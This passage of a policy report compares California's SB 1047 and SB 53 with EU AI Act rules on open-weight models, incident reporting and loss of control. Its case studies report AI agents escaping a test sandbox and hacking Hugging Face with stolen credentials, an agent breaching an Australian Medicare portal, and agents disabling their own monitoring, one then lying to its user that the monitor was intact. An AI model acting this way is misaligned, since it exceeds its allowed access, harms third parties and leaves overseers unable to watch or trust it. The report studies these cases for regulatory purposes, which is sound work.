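Open-weight models have generally been only months behind the best closed ones in capability. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year in February 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it at about four months in September. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models had taken to match earlier closed ones. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177.

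Open models can lag by a different amount on a dangerous skill than on general tests. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned that open models' growing cyber capabilities created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

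If a hosted model is the first to guide novices through making a weapon, the gap gives officials time to study the danger while the model's developer still controls every copy. But a downloadable model with similar abilities will probably follow within several months, unless developers filter those abilities out. California took almost nine months to turn SB 53 from a bill into law, longer than most estimates of the gap. A legislature that waited for a hosted model to demonstrate a danger would probably be too late to regulate the first open-weight model that posed the same danger.

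### The open-source objection to SB 1047

Supporters of open models value them because people can own and change them without anyone's approval. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a New Zealand broadcaster building Māori speech models and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," Krikorian writes. Mozilla also warns that one company could control access to AI, as one company once tried to do with the web.

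Open models also let a hospital keep patients' data on its own machines and let outside researchers look for flaws the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous.

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would destroy open-source AI because nobody could shut down every copy of an open model. Thezvi replied that they had misread the bill, which required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. Thezvi argued that this gave open models a special exemption from a rule that hosted models had to meet in full, but conceded that being unable to shut down a dangerous open model could be a serious problem in practice, whatever the law required.

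The release ban posed a greater difficulty for open models. If no safeguard can survive determined tampering, a developer could lawfully publish a very capable model only if it posed no unreasonable risk without its safeguards. For the most dangerous models, the bill might have banned open release in effect, though not explicitly.

Supporters could answer that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to prevent every harm. Thezvi and the section-by-section summary both noted that ordinary negligence law already requires such care. The $100 million cost threshold would also have exempted most open-source projects. A cassava model that fits on a phone is far too small to fall under any of these laws' frontier rules. However, smaller projects sometimes build on the weights of large models, so they could be hurt if developers stopped publishing those weights.

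The two sides disagree most about the few models that are both highly capable and downloadable. People who think society can adapt to new dangers believe a ban on publishing these models would sacrifice research, competition and privacy for an uncertain gain. People who doubt that society can adapt will accept those losses, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken refusal to publish, cannot be reversed. The argument has since moved to the federal government, which Mozilla reports debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

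### The argument from marginal risk

Defenders of open release often argue that lawmakers should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning only the danger it adds. If criminals can already download five models that write convincing scam emails, a sixth of similar quality adds very little danger. Preventing its release would deprive legitimate users of it without making anyone much safer.

SB 1047's supporters accepted part of this argument. The section-by-section summary said that the exclusion for public information limited the bill to marginal risks and left out "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". The summary also predicted that judges would ask whether an attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's actions.

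Bengio and colleagues raise two difficulties. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, because it depends on what people will do with a model after its release. Small increases can also add up. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer could describe its own contribution as minor, but the total risk would have risen by about 63%:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

How much an open-weight model seems to add also depends on what it is compared with. A fair comparison would be with what an attacker blocked by a closed model's host could already obtain and use without supervision. That attacker gains a great deal from a slightly weaker open-weight model because nobody can block their use of it. If the comparison is instead with closed models that are several months ahead, almost any open-weight model seems to add little.

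The accumulation is worse when a model cannot be recalled. If a host withdraws a dangerous model, the baseline risk that later releases are measured against can fall again. An open release raises that baseline permanently, and the next developer can cite that release as evidence that its own model adds little risk. SB 53 partly prevents this because its exclusion for public information does not count other foundation models as sources.

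## Incident reporting deadlines

Once a model is in use, its developer and the authorities can correct a mistake only if they learn about it. Frontier AI laws therefore require developers to report certain events to officials by a deadline.

A report leads to a correction in several steps. An event occurs, the developer discovers it, and the discovery starts the deadline. The developer then reports to an official, who decides what to do. Harm can continue throughout, so the deadline accounts for only part of the delay:

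total delay = time to discover + time to report + time to respond

If a developer takes 20 days to notice that criminals are using its hosted model to attack hospital computers, officials may not hear about it for 35 days under a 15-day deadline. A 72-hour deadline would cut that to 23 days. If better monitoring revealed the attacks after two days, the delay would be at most 17 days, even with the 15-day deadline.

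The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use copies of it, so it usually has to rely on victims, journalists or the police to report misuse. A short deadline makes little difference if the developer doesn't know that an incident has happened.

Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, so they can't simply wait for complaints. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

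A deadline that starts at discovery can favour a developer that doesn't look very hard for incidents. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by also starting the deadline when the developer learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so a developer could not have delayed its report until it finished investigating.

### The deadlines and the recipients

| Rule | Deadline | What starts it | Recipient |
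|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Learning of a safety incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Attorney General |
| SB 53, ordinary report | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent report | 24 hours | Discovering that such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
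| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | Becoming aware of a serious incident | National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules |

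New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

Under SB 53, developers send urgent reports to the police or a similar body because they can respond faster than the Office of Emergency Services, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025. The developer must still report to that office within 15 days. The report, which can be brief, gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

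Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A single event could require reports under both articles if a company built a high-risk system on another company's model.

Article 55 does not define "undue delay" in days. The Code of Practice supplies figures for the providers that have signed it, and they closely follow those in Article 73:

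| Event | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals, if it is also a serious incident | No separate tier | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days | No separate tier |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
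| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are for the first report. Under the Code, a provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

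The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, says that a company using a high-risk system should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the company takes on the provider's reporting duties under Article 73.

The Article 73 deadlines do not yet apply in practice. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, they will start with the postponed high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or, for systems in regulated products, 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the July 2026 postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the postponement still delays Article 73 indirectly, because the postponed rules include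 those that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 73 has no systems to apply to until they take effect.

### What officials can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a frontier developer. The office's web page for SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal where the public can also submit reports, which the office may choose not to review. The office and the Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law sets no deadline for the review and gives the office no power to order changes to a model.

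Under SB 1047, a developer would have reported incidents directly to the Attorney General, who could have asked a court for an injunction if the facts showed that the developer had broken the law.

Article 73 will also require national authorities in Europe to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and to notify the Commission immediately. If a provider reports a death on the tenth day, the authority should act by the seventeenth. Authorities can give a provider up to 15 working days to comply with an order to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a serious incident happens during a real-world trial of an unreleased system, the authority can suspend or end the trial.

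A provider that replaces a faulty hosted system overnight may erase the logs or settings that would explain the failure. Article 73 therefore requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The provider can still make an urgent fix once it has informed them.

### "Serious and irreversible disruption"

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, meaning assets and systems necessary for essential services. The Commission's draft guidance explains "serious" and "irreversible" for high-risk systems, and the Code uses the same phrase for general-purpose models.

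A disruption is serious if, for example, it might put lives in imminent danger, destroys key infrastructure, or disrupts social and economic activity. To judge whether it is irreversible, the European Commission would consider whether it involves:

- rebuilding physical infrastructure, or losing specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore;
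- permanent damage to a critical site, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
- the loss of a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

An operator could eventually repair much of this damage, even if replacing a substation took three years. The Commission therefore uses "irreversible" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, to include damage that is very slow or difficult to repair.

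The 15-day deadline for serious harm to property, rather than the two-day one, would therefore probably apply to the earlier example of a $1.2 billion attack on a power grid, which the companies repaired within a month. Repair time matters more than cost in this part of the definition, so a less expensive attack that put one substation out of service for years could require a report within two days.

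Elsewhere in the definition, the Commission would also consider whether the owner can restore damaged property to its former state and whether environmental damage is reversible. Property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a machine that cost €40,000, that is €2,000, compared with SB 53's threshold of $1 billion.

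But the deadlines do not consistently put irreversible harm first. Death is the clearest case of irreversible harm, yet a provider has ten days to report one, longer than it has to report damage to a water or power network. The draft guidance does not explain the difference, but it is possibly because a damaged network continues to endanger people, so officials need to know sooner.

After two days, a provider may not know how long repairs will take. The Commission advises a provider in doubt to send an initial report anyway. If providers follow this advice, the word "irreversible" will exclude few events at first. It matters more once engineers have inspected the damage.

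The condition can also exclude disruptions for which an early warning would be especially useful. If an AI system shuts down a city's water supply for a day and nobody is hurt, the disruption is serious but reversible. A prompt report might help other cities avoid the same failure. Other EU laws partly fill this gap by requiring infrastructure operators to warn the authorities within 24 hours of significant disruptions, whether or not they are permanent. But an operator whose pumps stopped may not know that a model caused the failure.

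The draft guidance narrows Article 73 considerably because of those other laws. Under Article 73, providers of AI systems that manage critical infrastructure would report only infringements of fundamental rights. They would have to report software that kept cutting off power to poor neighbourhoods, because it discriminated. If the same software wrecked the grid, they would report it under the infrastructure laws instead. The two-day tier might therefore seldom apply to the high-risk systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure. The tier would matter more under the Code, because a general-purpose model could help an attacker disrupt infrastructure that the model was never meant to manage.

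### What counts as an incident in California

SB 1047 defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident;
- important technical or administrative controls fail;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
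- the model acts on its own, other than at a user's request.

If thieves had copied the weights of a model that could help people make nerve agents, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt.

SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, as reproduced by AGORA, requires actual harm in three of its four categories:

- unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
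- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its developer, in certain circumstances, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The legislature did not add the injury condition for weights until the amendments of 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" and said it narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Its analysis does not cover what the state would lose by learning of a theft later.

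Reporting stolen model weights immediately could help the police find the thief's servers before anyone makes more copies. SB 53's deadline may be too late for that. The Code is closer to SB 1047 because it has a separate tier, with a five-day deadline, for serious breaches involving stolen weights.

The injury condition also limits SB 53's 24-hour rule, which applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer learns that a terrorist group has stolen its weights and plans an attack tomorrow, but nobody has been hurt yet, the theft does not qualify as a critical safety incident and the 24-hour deadline does not apply. Other laws might still require a warning, and most developers would presumably call the police.

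The Assembly committee seems to have expected this rule to cover more. In its example, a developer detects that its model "helped develop a bioweapon" and must then notify law enforcement. But a weapon that has not been used may not yet have caused any harm. A court might follow the committee's example when interpreting the law, but the text only weakly supports that reading.

A similar difficulty arises early in an outbreak. If a model helped someone release a pathogen and ten people were ill, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk had not yet materialised, because the law's threshold is more than 50 casualties. Waiting until that threshold was crossed would defeat the purpose of an urgent report, and a court might well reject the argument, but the law does not settle the question.

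SB 53's reporting requirement is broader than SB 1047's for open-weight models. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives "controlled by the developer", so misuse of a copy downloaded by someone else might not have counted. SB 53 covers incidents "pertaining to" any of a developer's frontier models, with no condition about who controls the copy. A developer that learned that a downloaded copy had contributed to a mass killing would have to report it.

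### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular repository for open-source AI tools, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software.

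The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, so they broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

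At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No injuries were reported, and nothing suggested losses near $1 billion. The deception category does not require an injury, but the state evidently did not think it applied either. Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models at Anthropic and Meta.

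Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The failure of OpenAI's isolated environment fits the bill's category for critical failures of controls, and the models were acting on their own. It is less clear whether the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that it only revealed a danger that already existed. A regulator could have replied that models with internet access, disabled safety filters and stolen credentials were more dangerous than the same models in isolation. Wiener's view seems more likely to be right, but the bill's wording leaves room for dispute.

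The Code's five-day deadline would apply to a cyberattack by a provider's model if the breach was serious. However, at least one of the models was unreleased, and the AI Act's duties for providers mainly concern models they place on the EU market. The Commission also could not enforce those duties until August, after the attack.

A report would not have stopped this attack, since Hugging Face ended it before OpenAI knew its models were involved. Mission Local writes that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and that Reuters later linked the company to a separate incident that month in which agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI had reported an escape in May, officials could have asked about its test environment weeks before the July attack, which might have prevented it. It is uncertain whether what OpenAI saw in May would have supported a "reasonable belief" under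 SB 1047. OpenAI still controlled the models, so it could have stopped the tests at any time.

The public learned about the breach because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also gave outside investigators access, but limited their review to 18 days and had them agree not to assess how well it responded. A report under SB 53 would not necessarily have revealed more, because the law requires only a brief statement and exempts reports from public records requests. But an official who received it could have asked further questions.

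After the breach, California's Attorney General began an investigation and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An event below SB 53's reporting threshold can therefore still lead to a lawsuit, but only if the authorities learn of it some other way.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

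In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government was not told about the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the breach's minor effects were far below its thresholds. Under SB 1047, the breach might have counted if it increased the risk of a critical harm, but one intrusion into a data portal is weaker evidence of increased risk than the Hugging Face attack. In the EU, an equivalent breach of a European health insurer's portal could have fallen into the Code's five-day tier. If it infringed patients' right to privacy, the 15-day tier might also have applied.

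A lower threshold alone would not ensure that foreign governments or victims learn of an incident. SB 53's reports go to California, and the law says they may then be passed to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments or victims. OpenAI could have sent California a report the next day, and Australia might still have heard nothing until September. KQED contrasts the lack of any mandatory public disclosure of AI incidents with California's rule that hacked companies must reveal data breaches.

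An early warning can help a victim even when officials elsewhere can do little. Within a few days, the operator of a breached portal can change passwords, search its access logs and tell patients if someone has seen their records. After three months, it may have deleted the logs. A warning can also give patients time to watch for fraud, although it can't make copied medical records secret again.

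### Which harms an early report can limit

The value of a fast report depends on how quickly the harm spreads and on whether anyone can still interrupt it. Consider an engineered disease that infects 100 people by the time a developer discovers its model's role, with cases doubling every three days:

| Time until the report | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 126 |
| 72 hours | 200 |
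| 5 days | 317 |
| 10 days | 1,008 |
| 15 days | 3,200 |

These figures assume that nobody else slows the outbreak in the meantime. Hospitals would probably notice it themselves, but the developer might know which pathogen the attacker had tried to make and how, which could save doctors days of work. For a spreading harm like this, reporting within 72 hours instead of 15 days makes a very large difference. Earlier reporting benefits only people not yet infected, since deaths that have already occurred can't be reversed.

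A cyberattack that lasts a few hours is over before any of these deadlines, but a report can still help if the attacker might use the same method again. Once officials know which software flaw a model exploited, they can warn other companies to fix it. The warning is much more useful if the model is hosted, because its developer can also block the attacker's account or suspend the model.

Neither officials nor the developer of an open-weight model can stop people from using copies of it. A five-day reporting deadline is still of some use, because a report can help people protect likely targets, for instance by fixing the flaw an attack would exploit or asking laboratories to check orders for a particular chemical. But defenders have to keep protecting every target for as long as the copies work, while the developer of a hosted model might end the danger with one decision.

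Early reports could help most with small, repeated harms, because the first report can prevent many later losses. The high thresholds in California's rules largely exclude these harms. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 1,000 people over a year, a report after the first ten thefts could help stop the other 990.

### Noise, burden and confidentiality

Regulators have reasons not to want every failure reported. The European Commission argues that restricting Article 73 to serious incidents has a "filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not mean the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". An office with few AI specialists could miss a dangerous event if it also received reports of hundreds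 of failed password attacks.

A low reporting threshold need not produce many reports. SB 1047 covered only security problems that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Few companies develop frontier models, and the theft of a complete set of weights should be rare. A law could require prompt notice of such a theft without covering ordinary security problems.

Newsom's expert group favoured a mix of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, to gather as much evidence as possible. SB 53 follows this structure by letting members of the public submit reports too. But outsiders rarely know what happened inside a company's test environment, so their reports cannot replace a developer's duty to report its own near misses.

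Reporting also takes developers' time, often while their engineers are busy containing an emergency. Short initial reports reduce this burden, and the draft EU guidance accepts incomplete ones. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so developers need not follow both. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may encourage companies to report if they fear a report would be used against them, though it does not prevent a lawsuit over the incident itself.

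Finding incidents may cost much more than reporting them. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after the Hugging Face breach it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for events such as break-ins (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company said its stronger controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Fortune that competitors might lack the resources to absorb such costs. A monitoring rule could therefore protect OpenAI's lead as well as the public. That is a reason to examine how a rule would affect smaller companies, but it doesn't show that monitoring is unnecessary. Newsom's November proposals would also widen reporting.

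Confidentiality is a stronger argument for limiting who sees a report than for limiting what developers must report. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help an attacker repeat it, and it might reveal trade secrets. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state must consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity before it shares the reports. These protections would apply equally to reports of stolen weights or near misses.

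Secrecy may prevent other developers and potential victims from ever learning what went wrong. California's anonymised yearly reports on incidents, due from January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The yearly reports may not resolve that doubt, since a year with no reported incidents could mean that no critical incidents occurred, that developers missed them, or that developers found them but did not report them.

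## Loss of control in SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

A developer that hosts its model can stop it only if someone notices a problem and every working copy is on machines the developer controls. Publishing the weights gives up control of the copies. Even if the weights are never published, a model that escapes its developer's control can end up on machines the developer doesn't control, and it may also keep people from noticing the problem.

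Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software and starts to ignore the limits on its task. If its monitor is working, an engineer sees an alert and ends the session within minutes. If the agent has disabled the monitor, the engineer could still end the session but has no reason to. If the agent has also copied its weights to a rented server abroad, ending the session no longer stops the model.

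A developer can finish its tests before the date of an open-weight release. A law cannot set a similar deadline for loss of control, which could happen during training, testing, or use by the company's own staff. A duty that only has to be met before release may therefore come too late.

### Four provisions in SB 53

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the enacted text of the law, deals with loss of control in four places:

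| Provision | Condition | Must someone be hurt? | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable risk of mass harm from a model "evading the control" of its developer or user | No | Large developers must cover it in their frameworks |
| Loss-of-control incident | Loss of control causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Report it to the state |
| Deception incident | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk | No | Report it to the state |
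| Internal use | A large developer uses its own frontier models | No | Manage the risk and send the state regular summaries |

The phrase "evading the control" covers some disasters that the rest of the definition misses. Apart from weapons, the rest covers only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model without meaningful oversight. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant overrides its operators' limits to raise output, and the resulting leak injures 200 people. The agent probably committed none of those crimes, because the injuries were unintended, but it did evade its user's control.

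The words "or user" matter most for open-weight models. A developer has no control over a downloaded copy, so the copy can only evade the user's control. A copy that follows a criminal's orders would not fall under this provision, though it might fall under the one on weapons.

The threshold of 50 people does not apply to a loss-of-control incident, for which one injury is enough, even a minor one. Damage to property does not count, so a runaway agent that destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone would not trigger a report under this provision. Neither would a model that had copied itself to a thousand outside servers but had not yet injured anybody, even though the developer might by then have no way to recall it.

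The deception provision applies, even without an injury, when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exception for evaluations protects useful tests in which developers deliberately try to get models to deceive them, for instance by making a monitor easy to switch off. If developers had to report every model that behaved deceptively in these tests, they might run fewer of them. The exception depends on the test's purpose, so it would not cover a model that lied to its testers during a chemistry evaluation.

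A drawback is that a developer who discovers in a test that a model will disable its monitor need not report this as an incident. A test is the safest place to discover it, because the developer still controls every copy. The state may learn of the discovery later, in a summary of the developer's risk assessments.

The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to apply, because someone has to connect a lie about, say, a log file to a possible event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The word "demonstrates" may make this easier, since a lie can reveal that a model was already more dangerous than its developer thought. A developer could answer that "increased" requires the risk itself to have risen, and the law does not settle which reading is correct.

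### Models that only the developer uses

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. A model that only the company's staff use may never need one, even if it writes the company's code and has access to its servers.

The law partly fills this gap for large developers. Their frameworks must describe how they review safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The frameworks must also cover the risks of internal use, including those from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This part of SB 53 is the most likely to prevent a loss of control, because it concerns decisions a company makes while it can still restrict the model. As with the rest of the framework, the company decides how strict to be.

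Every three months, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

These summaries cover assessments, not incidents, and the law sets no minimum content for them. If a company does little assessment, its summaries will contain little information. On the default schedule, the state might learn of a worrying assessment almost three months after the company finished it. Although a model could escape from a small laboratory as easily as from a large one, developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to submit summaries.

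### The Code's approach

The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

That description is close to a test of whether a model can be recalled, since nobody can recall a model that nobody can shut down. Read literally, it would even cover an open-weight model from the day of its release. But the Code gives causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, so the description evidently refers to loss of control through the model's own behaviour.

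For this risk, a developer has to consider what its model can do and what it tends to do. The capabilities listed in the Code include working autonomously, evading human oversight, copying itself and automating AI research. The tendencies include departing from human intentions, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems.

A model's tendencies matter more for loss of control than for most weapons risks. With a nerve agent, the harmful intention comes from a human user who gets the knowledge from the model. In loss of control, a model that could disable its monitor but never does is much less of a problem than one that does so whenever the monitor gets in the way. Tendencies are also harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The Code therefore includes the ability to reason about whether an evaluation is under way among the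 capabilities it lists.

The EU Code also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. If a company expected that within a year it would have a model that could copy itself to outside machines, officials could begin preparing before the model existed.

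The company's lighter tests continue throughout a model's life, and their timing can depend on the stage of development, who has access, or the model's "affordances" (the tools and permissions available to it). A company could require a new test before giving an agent internet access. For loss of control, this is a more useful trigger than a launch date, because an agent with internet access can cause harm outside the company even if the company never sells it.

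Staff might use the model for months after only the lighter tests, before the full assessment that precedes launch. The Code's framework must take account of models that signatories are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", which seems to include internal use. The AI Act itself is narrower. One of its recitals indicates that a model is generally not considered on the market if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept its most capable model for its own research might therefore have no EU obligations for that model.

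To prevent a model from escaping, the Code's security measures treat it as a possible insider threat that might copy out its own weights, and they call for isolated environments. The Code also requires companies to keep records before an incident occurs, because information leading up to it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. An agent that disables its monitor could destroy such evidence.

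### Autonomous behaviour and escape in SB 1047

SB 1047's safety incidents included two forms of loss of control, even if no one was injured: a model "autonomously engaging" in behaviour that no user had requested, and the "escape" of model weights.

The clause on autonomous behaviour was in one way broader than SB 53's provision on deception, because the model did not have to deceive anybody. An agent that openly announced it was leaving its test environment could have qualified. The clause was harder to apply when an agent used forbidden means to carry out a request. If a user asks an agent to speed up a program and it deletes a security check to do so, the user requested the speedup but not the deletion.

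The escape clause would have required the developer to tell the state when it could not recall a model, even if the escaped copy had not hurt anyone. The developer might not have had to report what the copy did next, because the reporting duty did not clearly extend to copies outside the developer's control.

SB 1047's risk assessment and its ban on unreasonable risk also applied before a company used a model internally for anything other than training or testing. These rules were stronger than SB 53's requirement that developers describe their approach to internal use. They would not have prevented an escape during training or testing, where the bill relied on its security rules and on the developer's ability to shut the model down.

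### Two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) summarizes two cases, described by OpenAI in October 2026, in which the company's agents weakened the systems that monitored them. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent, while migrating a program, had removed the program's link to a monitor to match a reference version, and had then falsely told the user that the link had not been removed.

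Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but acknowledged it had no "satisfying explanation". According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

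Under SB 53, the first case probably would not count as a deception incident. The agent suppressed alerts, but there is no report that it lied or hid what it had done. A regulator could argue that suppressing alerts is itself deceptive, because without them the security team would assume that nothing was wrong, but this would be a strained reading of the phrase "deceptive techniques".

The second case is closer because the agent made a false statement about a monitor. If the user was an OpenAI employee, as the internal setting suggests, the agent deceived its developer. OpenAI could reply that the agent had already removed the monitor without needing the lie. But a lie that stops someone from restoring a monitor also subverts it. The exception for evaluations would not apply in either case, since the agents were doing ordinary work.

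Whether the second case was reportable would then depend mainly on the risk condition, and several important facts are missing:

- whether the models' training exceeded 10^26 operations;
- how long the monitoring was off, and whether other monitors were still working;
- whether the agents could have reached model weights, outside networks or dangerous tools;
- whether the false answer delayed the repair of the monitor.

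The increase in catastrophic risk was probably slight if a second monitor detected the change within minutes, but OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the increase was slight if an agent with access to model weights worked unobserved for three days.

SB 53's rules on internal use fit both cases better, because they expressly cover models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI must describe in its framework how it handles such risks, and it must follow that framework. If OpenAI reassessed the risk after these events, it should send the state a summary. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders may never learn whether the cases appeared in one.

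The two cases would probably have fitted SB 1047's category for failures of important technical controls better than its clause on autonomous behaviour. OpenAI would have had to report the cases only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so much the same facts would have mattered.

OpenAI has signed the Code, but a disabled monitor is not a serious incident under the Code unless it leads to serious harm or a serious security breach. The cases are still evidence of a tendency to evade oversight. If they undermined OpenAI's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, the company would have to repeat its full assessment. Whether it must do so depends on whether the models were on the EU market or on their way to it, and on what OpenAI told the AI Office about their monitoring.

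Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the monitoring cases in the lawsuit that followed the Hugging Face breach. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's later research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. If both are right, one company's reports would be useful to the other developers, but SB 53 does not require the state to share them.

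### Before or after control is lost

Each law intervenes at different points as a developer loses control:

| Stage | Can the developer still stop the model? | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
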